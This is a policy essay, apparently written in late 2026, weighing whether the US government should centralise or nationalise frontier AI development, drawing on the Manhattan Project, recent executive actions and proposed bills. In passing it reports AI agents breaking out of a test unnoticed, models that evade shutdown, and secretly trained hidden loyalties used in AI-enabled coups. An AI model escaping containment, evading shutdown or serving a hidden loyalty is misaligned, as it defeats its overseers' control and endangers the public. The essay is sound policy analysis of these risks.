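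**Compulsory supply.** The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 at the start of the Korean War, lets the president make companies accept defence orders and put them ahead of other customers' orders. In 2023 President Biden used the act's information-gathering powers to require reports from companies training very large models, in an order that Trump revoked in 2025. Hegseth went much further in February 2026, when he threatened to use the act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without its two restrictions.

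It isn't clear that the act would have allowed this. Its regulations let a company turn down an order for something it doesn't supply, and Anthropic could have argued that it had never sold an unrestricted Claude. The Pentagon's best reply would have been that the model was the same and only the contract differed. The California judge's later finding that the two disputed limits existed only in the contract would have supported that reply. Hegseth excluded Anthropic instead, so no court had to decide. The answer matters for a Manhattan Project because an order to hand over an existing product demands much less than an order to train a new one, which needs the willing work of people who can resign.

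**Soft nationalisation** means government control of private companies through contracts, security rules and emergency powers, without ownership. The railways are a rather extreme example. In December 1917 President Wilson took over their operation to relieve wartime congestion, while shareholders kept their shares and received a guaranteed rent. The government handed the railways back in 1920.

Soft nationalisation of AI would probably happen in stages. A company might first take classified contracts, then accept security clearances for its staff, then need permission to serve foreign customers, and finally agree to give the government first use of its chips in a crisis. Each step could be reasonable, and Congress might never vote on the whole arrangement. The best test of whether soft nationalisation has happened is whether the company can still refuse the government something important.

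By that test, the United States hadn't nationalised its AI companies by early December 2026. It had used several of the tools, but separately and sometimes in ways that worked against each other. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, lost the business and kept operating. Other companies chose to work more closely with the state. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records that eight AI companies agreed in May to put their systems on the Pentagon's classified networks. This makes the government a bigger customer but doesn't give it command of the companies. In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave Hegseth 90 days to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, partly so that AI systems respect the chain of command. The directive governs what the military does with AI, and companies still decide what they build.

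**Full nationalisation** has a precedent in nuclear energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made all fissile material government property. In 1954, Congress allowed private companies to own reactors. Nationalising nuclear technology was easier than nationalising AI would be, because the government had paid for almost everything it was claiming.

A president probably couldn't do the same to AI companies without Congress. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so on his own. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fairly for property it takes. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion after it went public, so buying that company alone at the market price would cost roughly 50 times as much as the Manhattan Project.

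Ownership and central direction are also separate choices. The US government owned the Hanford plant, but DuPont ran it. A state could likewise own the data centres for a single AI project and hire existing companies to run them. Or it could buy shares in several AI companies and let them compete, much as the US government bought about 10 percent of Intel in 2025 without taking over the design of its chips. A Manhattan Project for AI would need a single, centrally directed effort, but the government wouldn't necessarily need to own the companies.

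### The Genesis Mission

Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 with an executive order calling for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (*Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025, Federal Register). *Trump Signs EO Establishing Genesis Mission to Bolster AI Use* (Collins, 2025) reports that Wright invoked both the Manhattan Project and Apollo.

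The rest of the order sets up something quite different, a project that uses AI as a tool to improve science. It puts the Energy Department in charge of a computing platform meant to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers with federal research data, AI models for particular scientific fields, and software agents that help plan and run experiments. Officials hoped the platform would double the productivity of American research, according to the department's announcement, quoted in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025).

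There is also no single goal. The energy secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges in areas including fusion, biotechnology, critical materials and semiconductors. Other agencies could add more, and the department revises the list every year. The order's one early practical target was to show within 270 days, or by 21 August 2026, that the platform could begin work on at least one challenge.

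The order also gives the department very little new power or money. It told the secretary to identify computers that the government already had or that industry partners could offer, but gave no power to requisition any. The work is "subject to the availability of appropriations", so Congress has to supply the money. The legal research group LawAI noted that an executive order can't create new funding or legal authority by itself, so the mission would depend on Congress, other agencies and private partners. In December 2025 the department announced a little over $320 million for the mission, about 1 percent of what the Manhattan Project cost in today's money.

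The order differs most clearly from the 1942 project in how it treats companies. They join by agreement, and the department must set policies on who owns inventions and how partners may commercialise them. Two dozen organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed agreements in December 2025, and those three continued to build their own models for their own customers. The order is also more open than the Manhattan Project was. It provides for student fellowships and tells officials to look for chances to work with scientists abroad. It does require secure systems and vetting for users, as expected at laboratories that also look after nuclear weapons.

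Genesis ranks below voluntary review on the scale of state control, because the government asks AI companies for help and imposes nothing on them. It matters indirectly to a future centralised programme, by giving the national laboratories practice with modern AI. The laboratories already have cleared staff, large computers and experience of guarding secrets. LawAI sees the mission as a chance for the government to learn enough to oversee AI in science. A government that later wanted to build frontier models itself would need the same skills, and vastly more computing power than the order provides.

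### The Super Intelligence Force

The other effort, the Super Intelligence Force, is an AI task force, though its name sounds even more like a secret weapons project. Trump announced it on 4 October 2026 and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Five days earlier, Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their official communications. AI researchers use "super intelligence" differently, for systems far beyond human ability. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reproduced the text of the order.

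The force's job is to coordinate and advise. In a post quoted in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), Trump gave it the task of coordinating federal efforts to keep the United States in the lead and dealing with companies, consumer groups, religious organisations and infrastructure providers. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. None of them runs a laboratory that trains frontier models, and Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* noted that the force won't operate as a research laboratory.

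The White House released few details of the force's powers, so most public information about it comes from a charter that the Wall Street Journal and Politico obtained. The force had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and what the federal government should do about them, so its report is due around 1 February 2027. It is studying threats to finance, energy, transport, farming, emergency services, biosecurity and the water supply. It must also look at how companies report breaches and jailbreaks, and recommend better responses under the government's existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

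The strongest measure in the reported charter is a possible law requiring AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get round their safeguards. UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US*, relaying Deutsche Welle, reported that the force may consider recommending such a law, along with automatic alerts. Companies couldn't decline to report, as they can with voluntary review. The law would still regulate private developers, and it would be milder than the licensing rocket companies face.

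Other parts of the government have organised around the force without giving it an industrial role. The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November to coordinate AI investigations and prosecutions and to be the department's main contact with Clayton's group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Justice Department officials want to stop foreign states and criminals from misusing AI, and aren't trying to build it themselves.

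The week before Trump announced the force, AI company executives visited the White House and, according to Trump, signed a voluntary accord. The Associated Press, in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), wrote that the industry would effectively police itself under the accord. A government about to take over AI development would have little reason to ask the industry to police itself.

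Clayton shares the Manhattan Project's sense of a race. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", and that being first would help the country deal with dangers from its adversaries. But his models for managing the race come from financial regulation. He has said he expects rules for AI to develop through dialogue, and has pointed to the way the Securities and Exchange Commission, which he used to chair, and the Federal Reserve manage risk.

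Lori Trahan, the Democrat who co-wrote the Frontier Act, complained that the force had no lasting strategy backed by Congress, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. She was asking for stronger safeguards, not a state laboratory, but her objection also applies to a laboratory. The charter gives the force 120 days, after which Wiles can extend it or pass its work to another agency, according to N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, a Croatian report on Politico's copy of the charter. The Manhattan Project had factories, 125,000 workers and a general with the authority to spend money on both.

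## The case for a single state programme

The Genesis Mission and the Super Intelligence Force both leave AI development with the companies. People who want the government to take it over usually rely on five premises, though few of them spell out all five:

1. Advanced AI is near.
2. It will be decisive for national security.
3. Private companies can't protect it or govern it.
4. The state can.
5. One project is better than several.

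If all five are true, the United States should set up a centralised state programme soon. If only the fifth is false, the government should guard and supervise several companies instead of merging them.

### Aschenbrenner's Project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in his June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he compared leaving superintelligence to start-ups with letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He expected some kind of government project by 2027 or 2028, in which Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and electricity, the leading AI companies would more or less voluntarily merge, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

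He imagined a joint venture between AI developers, cloud providers and the state, and didn't think the government would need to own the companies. The venture might deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. This would be soft nationalisation on a scale the United States hasn't tried in peacetime. Once the most dangerous period was over, companies could go back to selling civilian products. He pointed out that Boeing built bombers for the military before using the same technology in the 707 airliner.

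Aschenbrenner called his main claim descriptive, meaning that he was predicting a government project whether or not it was a good idea. But he also recommended one, calling it the only sane option. The prediction could come true even if the recommendation is wrong. For example, a frightened president might take over the AI companies after an attack or a theft, and do it badly.

### The Commission's recommendation

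In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation to Congress was to set up and pay for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, with the aim of "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence, or AGI (USCC, *Recommendations*). The Commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every kind of mental work.

The Commission proposed that Congress authorise and fund multiyear contracts between government agencies and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also proposed that the defence secretary give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the Pentagon's purchasing system, which makes suppliers fill those orders before any others. The Manhattan Project had similar priority for scarce materials.

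Neither measure would merge the companies or put an official in charge of their research. Tong noted in the Reuters story *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the Commission stressed public-private partnerships and gave no specific investment strategy. Despite its wording, the recommendation was closer to a very large purchasing programme than to the Manhattan Project model. The Commission clearly believed the first two premises but offered little support for the fifth.

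A year later, USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) picked out ten of its 28 recommendations as the most important. Nine were public, and none of those called for a programme to build AGI. One would have let Chinese customers rent the most advanced American chips through the cloud but not buy them. Another set a national goal for the United States to lead in quantum computing by 2030. The tenth, on competition with China in advanced technology, is in a classified annex, so the public can't tell whether it calls for an AGI programme.

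The Commission published its next report on 18 November 2026, with 30 recommendations. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) listed AI, chips and data security as the report's main themes.

### How well the premises hold up

The first premise looks stronger than it did in 2024. Aschenbrenner forecast that AI would widely automate software engineering and other office work by 2027 or 2028, and that superintelligence would follow by 2030. This timetable looks more plausible now, because by late 2026 AI companies were already using their models to write software and speed up their own research. His political forecast has held up less well so far. He expected officials in Washington to start asking in 2026 or 2027 whether they needed a Manhattan Project for AI. That period has not yet ended, but although officials are worried, they have mostly chosen voluntary tests, limits on access and task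 forces.

The second premise depends on how quickly an army can turn a better model into better weapons. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of a few months could be decisive in a war, but he also thought the United States would need years to rebuild its forces around superintelligence. In that case, a rival a few months behind would have time to catch up. He would answer that superintelligence speeds up the rebuilding, but building factories, testing weapons and training soldiers all take time. A short lead matters more in hacking, where an attacker could use a new model on the day it was finished.

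On the third premise, the evidence against the companies has grown. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) concluded after a year's investigation that the Chinese Communist Party had almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing their models. Aschenbrenner also argued that the companies' special governance arrangements had collapsed at their first test. The obvious example is OpenAI, whose board fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within days. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice when its agents broke out of their test in July 2026.

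The case for a single state programme assumes that private companies can't do these jobs, but most of this evidence shows only that they haven't. They have worked under very few legal requirements, and nobody knows how well they would protect their models if they had to by law and intelligence agencies helped them. The RAND finding supports government assistance, which a company can receive without giving up control of its research.

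The fourth premise is the weakest. Aschenbrenner admitted that he wasn't confident a government project would be competent, and the history he draws on shows why. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic weapons in 1939, but the resulting committee gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his research, about $135,000 today. Then for months it ignored a British finding that a bomb was feasible. Leo Szilard, the physicist who had drafted Einstein's letter, thought officials had delayed the project by at least a year. The government eventually did the job well, but with a competent general in charge and companies such as DuPont doing much of the work.

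Aschenbrenner's better argument for the state is that it has a chain of command. He argues that courts, elections, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American military for more than two centuries, while nothing comparable restrains a company's chief executive. This is a serious argument about who should command a weapon, but it is less convincing for secret research, because courts and voters can't easily check a project they don't know about. Most members of Congress didn't know about the Manhattan Project, and neither did the vice president. Aschenbrenner suggested that the Senate confirm the new project's key officials.

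Even if the first four premises are true, they show only that the government should be heavily involved. The case for a single project depends on five further arguments, about theft, racing, accidents, resources and public control.

### Is one project easier to guard?

A thief who wants a frontier model can attack whichever company has the weakest security. Merging the companies would leave fewer systems to defend, and the government could protect the remaining project with its best people. Researchers might need security clearances, work in sealed rooms and accept limits on leaving. Aschenbrenner thought that, in some sense, security alone made a government project necessary.

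Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is more doubtful about the security benefits. A single project would be a more valuable target, so foreign spies would try harder to get in and might start sooner. It would also be large. Some weaknesses grow with the number of projects, but others grow with the number of people and buildings, so one very big project could have more ways in than several small ones. The government could instead defend several companies, or set a strict security standard and require them to meet it at their own expense.

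Forethought's researchers argue that better security would shut out criminals and poorer states, which can't spend much on an attack. It would do less against China, which is among the most capable attackers and would have the strongest reason to try. A single project might therefore do more to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists than to preserve America's lead over China, although preserving that lead is usually why its supporters want it.

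Guards also can't stop rivals from copying the capabilities of American models that companies sell. In a joint report published in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models. One way to extract them is to send a model huge numbers of questions and train a cheaper one on its answers, which can be done without entering the developer's building. A state programme could stop this completely only by keeping its models off the market, which would deny the public their benefits.

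The committee also found that businesses across the American economy were using Chinese models that anyone can download and that perform close to the frontier. In 2024 Aschenbrenner expected openly published models to lag a couple of years behind the leading models. If the gap is much shorter, even a perfectly guarded American project would protect only a small lead.

### Racing at home and abroad

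Companies that fear losing to one another have a reason to cut short their safety work. Merging them would remove most of that pressure. It would also make it easier for the United States to slow down for a few months to solve a safety problem, which Aschenbrenner called spending some of its lead. At present, a company that slows down alone may lose customers to the others.

Forethought's researchers expect a merger to reduce racing at home, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project could still compete, as the Manhattan Project's uranium plants did for resources during the war. Competition between companies also has some good effects. Rivals look for faults in one another's models, publish safety research to seem more responsible, and may win customers by making a safer product, if customers can tell which one is safer. A monopoly would have less reason to do any of this.

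The effect on the race with China could go either way. If the merged project pulled further ahead, it could have more room to be careful, but China might respond by centralising its own work and speeding up. Bureaucracy might also slow the American project. The note makes the good political point that leaders who set up a project to beat China will find it hard to stop at the crucial moment, even with a comfortable lead. The Commission's phrase "racing to and acquiring" would make a pause look like failure.

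AI companies could slow down without merging. In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking Washington to help create international tools for slowing AI development. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that the petition had more than 1,200 signatures by early August and that Altman had talked with the White House about building such tools. If the government could make every company slow down at once, none would fall behind by being careful. That would give the country much of the benefit of a single project while leaving several companies in business. But it would need rules the government could enforce, and Congress hasn't passed any.

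### Counting the chances of an accident

Having fewer projects might also mean fewer chances of disaster. Suppose five companies are trying to build advanced AI, and each has a 3 percent chance of causing a disaster. (The 3 percent is invented, because nobody knows the real figure.) If the risks are independent, the chance that all five avoid one is 0.97⁵, or about 86 percent, which leaves about a 14 percent chance of at least one disaster.

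On this count alone, a single project would therefore be safer if its risk were below 14 percent. It could be four times as dangerous as any one company and still reduce the total risk. That condition seems easy to meet, which is the simplest good argument for centralisation.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the companies' failures are independent. AI companies use similar methods, buy the same chips and hire one another's researchers. If all five rely on the same safety technique and it has a hidden flaw, they may all fail together, and having five companies is then hardly more dangerous than having one. Competition, however, makes having several companies more dangerous because each becomes less careful. The table shows how much these assumptions matter.

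| Assumption about the five companies | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| 3 percent risk each, all independent | 14.1 percent |
| 3 percent risk each, with 2 points from a flaw they all share and 1 point from each company's own mistakes | 6.8 percent |
| 3 percent risk each, all of it from a shared flaw | 3 percent |
| Racing raises each company's risk to 5 percent, all independent | 22.6 percent |

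In each row, a single project would be no worse than the companies if its risk did not exceed the figure in the right-hand column. In the second row, there is a 98 percent chance that the shared flaw is absent, and each company has a 99 percent chance of avoiding its own mistakes. Multiplying 0.98 by 0.99 five times gives about a 93.2 percent chance of avoiding every failure, which leaves a risk of 6.8 percent.

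The calculation also uses the number of projects when it should use the number of dangerous systems. The Manhattan Project paid for four ways of making bomb material in case some failed, and a modern programme might train several powerful models at once for the same reason. If each model had its own chance of escaping control, merging the companies would not reduce the overall risk unless the programme built fewer models.

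It also leaves out learning. Smaller accidents at one company can warn the others, as the July break-in did. Managers of a secret programme could hide an embarrassing accident more easily, and no rival would be looking for it. Finally, the table counts all disasters equally, but a project that controlled most of the country's AI chips might build a more powerful system than any one company could, and losing control of that system might be worse.

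These complications don't defeat the argument. If racing makes companies careless and their mistakes are mostly independent of each other, five projects could be much more dangerous than one. But supporters of a merger can't assume that the risks are independent and multiply them. They also need to explain why a government programme would be careful, which returns to the doubtful fourth premise.

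### Does the work need the government's money?

In 1942 only the government could pay for the Manhattan Project's factories, but private investors can now spend on that scale. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* noted that the yearly investment committed to Stargate, a private data-centre venture, roughly equalled the Manhattan Project's peak yearly cost in today's terms.

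The resource argument is stronger when it is about concentrating chips. If five companies each own a fifth of the chips, a merged project could run a training job five times larger than any of them could alone. Aschenbrenner wanted the project to use every chip it could find. But many of those chips run models for paying customers, so the government would have to cut off those customers or build many more chips.

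Forethought's researchers doubt that rising costs will force a merger anyway, though some people expect it. If advanced AI earned $300 billion a year and cost each developer $120 billion a year, two companies could split the revenue evenly and still make $30 billion each in profit, so a second company would have good reason to stay in the market. Costs would have to rise much faster than revenues before only one developer could survive, and antitrust law would discourage the last two from merging.

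The government can give AI development priority by speeding up permits for power stations, guaranteeing purchases and making suppliers fill urgent orders first. These measures could help several companies as easily as one. For example, the Commission's DX rating would cover items "in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" without requiring them to go to a single project.

### Public control

Some supporters care more about who makes the decisions about AI than about beating China. Altman has sometimes sounded like one of them. Days after the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with emergency powers, he wrote in a question session on X that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". He added that this didn't seem very likely on the current trajectory, and that he wanted a close partnership between governments and AI companies. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize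 AI* collected the remarks.

At the same session, a developer asked whether OpenAI's contracts would oblige it to give the Pentagon access to AGI if it built it. Katherine Mulligan, who runs the company's national security partnerships, said no, because "we control which models we deploy". Her answer described the contracts accurately, and supporters of public control object to this arrangement because it lets a company that thinks its product might transform the world decide who may use it.

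That October, the national-security journalist Spencer Ackerman made the case from the left in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026). He called AI a weapon of mass destruction and argued that a few rich owners couldn't be trusted with it. He cited an Anthropic researcher's estimate of a more than 10 percent chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade. He also wrote that outsiders can't tell whether the companies are building something that might cause extinction or committing fraud to raise their share prices.

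Some readers thought he wanted taxpayers to bail out the industry. Three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he wrote that the owners should get nothing. He thought the issue was sovereignty, meaning whether the public or the owners have the final say, and suggested using the Defense Production Act to win it for the public.

The law is a large obstacle to nationalisation. The act covers government orders, not ownership of companies, and the Constitution would require even Congress to pay the owners fairly. Ackerman's complaint about secrecy is stronger, but nationalisation is a strange remedy for it, because the public could learn more from laws requiring disclosure and independent inspectors than from moving the research into classified buildings. He also worries that AI is becoming embedded in the security state. A state programme would probably complete that process,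 and the danger that officials might abuse a monopoly on AI is at least as serious as the danger from private owners.

He was unfair to Anthropic on one point. He criticised a draft bill it supported because regulators could block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. He took this to mean that Anthropic thought smaller death tolls should be permitted. The draft may well have set the threshold too high, but a threshold for emergency federal action doesn't make smaller harms legal.

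A milder idea is for the public to own part of the companies. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed collecting shares in them through a tax, while President Trump was also considering public stakes. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) reports the reaction of David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who also warned against nationalisation. Fortune (2026) called a government stake in companies that burn tens of billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer".

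Public shares could spread the profits if AI becomes enormously valuable, but they wouldn't settle who controls it. They might even make control harder, because a government that owned part of OpenAI would lose money whenever it delayed a release. Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, thinks full nationalisation is more likely than his peers admit, and he told them for six months that it was coming.

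### Banning it instead

Aschenbrenner, the Commission and Ackerman disagree about who should control advanced AI, but all assume that somebody will build it. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, reject that assumption. On 3 September 2026 they announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Casar complained that cutting-edge AI is less regulated than the average food truck, and the two cited the July break-in and the companies' admissions that they don't fully understand their technology.

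The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would require developers to pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a review process in place, according to the summary by Sanders and Casar. Ordinary AI work could then resume, but superintelligence would remain illegal. The agency would monitor frontier models throughout their development, ensure that companies removed dangerous abilities such as evading a shutdown command, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligent system. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and the government could dissolve companies that broke the law. The sponsors modelled the prison terms on those for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

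The summary defines superintelligence in two ways. One definition covers any system that matches or exceeds people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The other covers a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first is broader than the Commission's definition of AGI, which requires a system to match people in every kind of mental work. Sanders and Casar would therefore criminalise the AGI that the Commission wanted the country to race towards.

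The broad definition is a problem because today's best models already match people at many mental tasks, so a prosecutor could argue that they count as superintelligence. The definition based on disempowerment is much closer to what the sponsors fear, but an agency would have trouble proving that a model had such an ability before the model used it. The bill remains a proposal, and when it was announced, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the full text wasn't available and that support for the bill was unclear.

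A ban would also need some of the same powers as a state programme. Inspectors would have to know where the large data centres were, what companies were training in them and how capable the resulting models were. But the ban would apparently stop the government as well as companies from building superintelligence, since the summary makes no exception for federal laboratories. Someone who accepts the third premise but doubts the fourth, and therefore trusts neither companies nor governments with the technology, has good reason to prefer the ban.

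In the accident example, a ban that worked everywhere would reduce the risk to zero, but one that worked only in the United States would leave foreign projects running. Two such projects, each with an independent 3 percent risk, would together have about a 6 percent chance of causing a disaster. Sanders and Casar accept that a national law isn't enough, and their bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence anywhere in the world.

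## How a centralised programme could fail

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists seven ways an American project racing to lead the world in AI could fail, roughly in the order they would arise. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to agree on a halt to the most advanced AI development, so they have reason to look hard for faults.

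| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Too small a lead | China overtakes the United States |
| Dangerous abilities spread | Terrorists obtain AI that helps them make biological weapons |
| War | A rival threatens or sabotages the project before it succeeds |
| Technical limits | The project needs more chips than the country owns, or current methods stop improving |
| Misalignment | The project builds AI with goals its makers didn't intend and loses control of it |
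| No decisive advantage | Superintelligence can't overcome another country's nuclear deterrent |
| Governance failure | Leaders use AI to seize power, or fear of abuse stops anyone from using it |

Barnett and Scher rate the risk of criminals or terrorists misusing AI as low under a centralised project, because the project could restrict access to its models. They rate the risks of war, loss of control and lasting authoritarian rule as high. They say less about some ordinary ways government programmes go wrong, such as slow hiring, a change of president and reluctance to stop.

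### Power without people who can refuse

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. Soldiers have to be willing to fire on a crowd, and civil servants have to process the arrests, so an order fails if enough of them refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could remove this check by doing the work of the people who might refuse.

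In an army with 10,000 human drone operators, each might refuse an unlawful order, so a plotter would have to win over or frighten most of them. If the army replaces them with copies of one AI model, the copies will usually respond alike, so the plotter needs only the few people who control the model's training and instructions.

A head of state could seize power openly by giving military and government work to AI systems that obey only the leader. Someone inside an AI project could also do it secretly by training a model to favour one person, and the hidden loyalty could spread if that model helped to build its successors. Or a few senior officials could keep exclusive access to AI that was better than everyone else at designing weapons, planning, persuasion and hacking.

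Forethought, which published this work, thinks a single project would make all of these easier. A company that kept its best model to itself would lose customers to its rivals, but a monopoly wouldn't. Fewer outside experts would be able to find a hidden loyalty, and fewer would have a reason to look. The project would probably also have closer ties to the White House, because a president can give more attention to one project than to five.

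Nobody has yet staged a coup this way, so the argument depends on reasoning about how one would work. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the nearest evidence, and it is mixed. Having several companies didn't preserve Anthropic's two limits, but Anthropic could at least refuse and take the government to court, neither of which a state laboratory could do.

As protections, Forethought's researchers suggest letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and legally barring the project from political lobbying or investing in the media. They admit that a government could reverse such rules more easily than it could get rid of real competitors. Davidson and colleagues also want rules against misuse and audits for secret loyalties, and they want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. A centralised state programme would, by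 design, rule out buying from several independent providers.

For these reasons Forethought guesses that centralising would do more harm than good, though it calls the question very uncertain. This seems to me the most serious of the failures, because voters and Congress can correct a slow or wasteful programme but might not be able to correct this one.

### One wrong bet

The Manhattan Project survived some bad guesses because it had alternatives. Los Alamos first planned to set off a plutonium bomb by firing one piece of plutonium into another. In 1944 its physicists discovered that plutonium from reactors gave off too many stray neutrons, so the bomb would have fizzled before the pieces met. Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around squeezing a ball of plutonium with explosives, an idea that a small group had been studying since 1943.

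Some help came from outside the project. Roosevelt had kept the Navy out of the bomb programme, but a Navy physicist, Philip Abelson, was separating uranium with heat on his own small budget. Oppenheimer heard how well this worked and urged Groves to copy it, which led to the S-50 plant at Oak Ridge.

In 1941 Walther Bothe, a physicist in Germany's nuclear programme, tested graphite for use in a reactor and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, because his sample was impure. In the United States, Leo Szilard suspected that the graphite there was impure too and obtained a purer supply, which Fermi used in the first reactor. The German army chose heavy water instead, which was scarce and became a target for Allied saboteurs. Historians disagree about how much Bothe's mistake mattered, since another German physicist had noticed the impurities and the army thought purer graphite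 would cost too much.

Google's researchers designed the transformer, but OpenAI did more to show the effects of making transformer models much bigger. Google had more money and chips, yet it reorganised its AI work only after OpenAI's ChatGPT became a sensation in late 2022. If a single state programme had owned most of the country's chips in 2019 and preferred another method, nobody else would have had enough chips to prove it wrong.

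A programme could protect itself by funding several teams with separate leaders and guaranteed chips. This would protect it less than independent rivals would, because one director could still cut a team whose results are inconvenient. But rivals don't guarantee variety either, since today's AI companies use similar methods.

### Clearances, mergers and resignations

A secret programme would have to vet its staff. In 2024 the government typically took about eight months to grant a top-secret clearance, and it normally clears only American citizens. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38 percent of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, compared with 37 percent in the United States. Some of those educated in China have since become American citizens, but a strict programme would lose many of the others.

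Groves dealt with this problem by overruling his own security officers. They distrusted Oppenheimer because of his left-wing associations, but in July 1943 Groves ordered them to clear him anyway because the project couldn't do without him. That decision worked out well, but the project also trusted Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team who was passing secrets to the Soviet Union.

Merging companies also takes time. Each has its own code and training methods, and Google mostly uses chips of its own design. Even Google's two main AI laboratories, which already had the same owner, took from their merger in April 2023 until December to release their first joint model, Gemini.

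Staff might also leave. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board brought back Sam Altman. Researchers who objected to working for the military could make a similar threat.

Suppose a merger halves the pace of research for nine months, after which the combined chips make the project 50 percent faster than the separate companies were. The project would lose four and a half months of progress in those nine months and need another nine to make up the loss, so it would take 18 months to break even.

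A delay sets a programme back further when the field is moving quickly. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. At that pace, a one-month delay means missing about as much progress as a two-month delay would have a year earlier.

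People who think AI is moving too fast might welcome the delay, but managers who fell behind in a race would be tempted to spend less time on safety. A government acting in a crisis is also unlikely to take the obvious precaution of clearing the staff and testing the combined systems before merging anything.

### A new president or a new Congress

A project with one sponsor depends on that sponsor's support. In 1993 Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, after spending about $2 billion and digging more than 20 kilometres of tunnel. Its estimated cost had more than doubled, and costs also grew on NASA's state-directed rocket. American physicists could still work at laboratories in Europe, but cancelling an AI programme would do more damage if the government had already absorbed the companies that could have replaced it.

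A president could also keep the programme and change its purpose. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Three months later President Truman publicly told the Commission to work on it anyway. He may have been right, since the Soviet Union tested its own in 1955, and elected leaders should be able to overrule scientists. But the same authority would let a president take a programme that Congress had funded for defence and safety research and use it to watch Americans or flatter the administration.

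Congress could write the programme's permitted purposes into law and fund it for several years at a time. Multi-year funding would protect the programme from sudden cancellation but also make it harder to stop if it was no longer needed.

### The bomb after Germany

Many of the Manhattan Project's scientists joined because they feared a German bomb. In November 1944 an American intelligence team read papers that German physicists had left in Strasbourg and found that Germany was not close to having one. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, resigned when he learned that the Germans had given up, and is the only scientist known to have left the project on moral grounds. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test, and work on the bomb continued.

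The government's aims had never been limited to Germany. Officials had discussed a Japanese target as early as 1943, and in September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan. Japan was still fighting, so the project still had a purpose, but it had lost the one that brought in many of its scientists.

The money already spent had become another reason to finish. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who managed the wartime economy, warned Roosevelt that the project had cost nearly $2 billion and that failure would bring relentless investigation. Rotblat recalled four decades later that the scientists' most common reason for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work.

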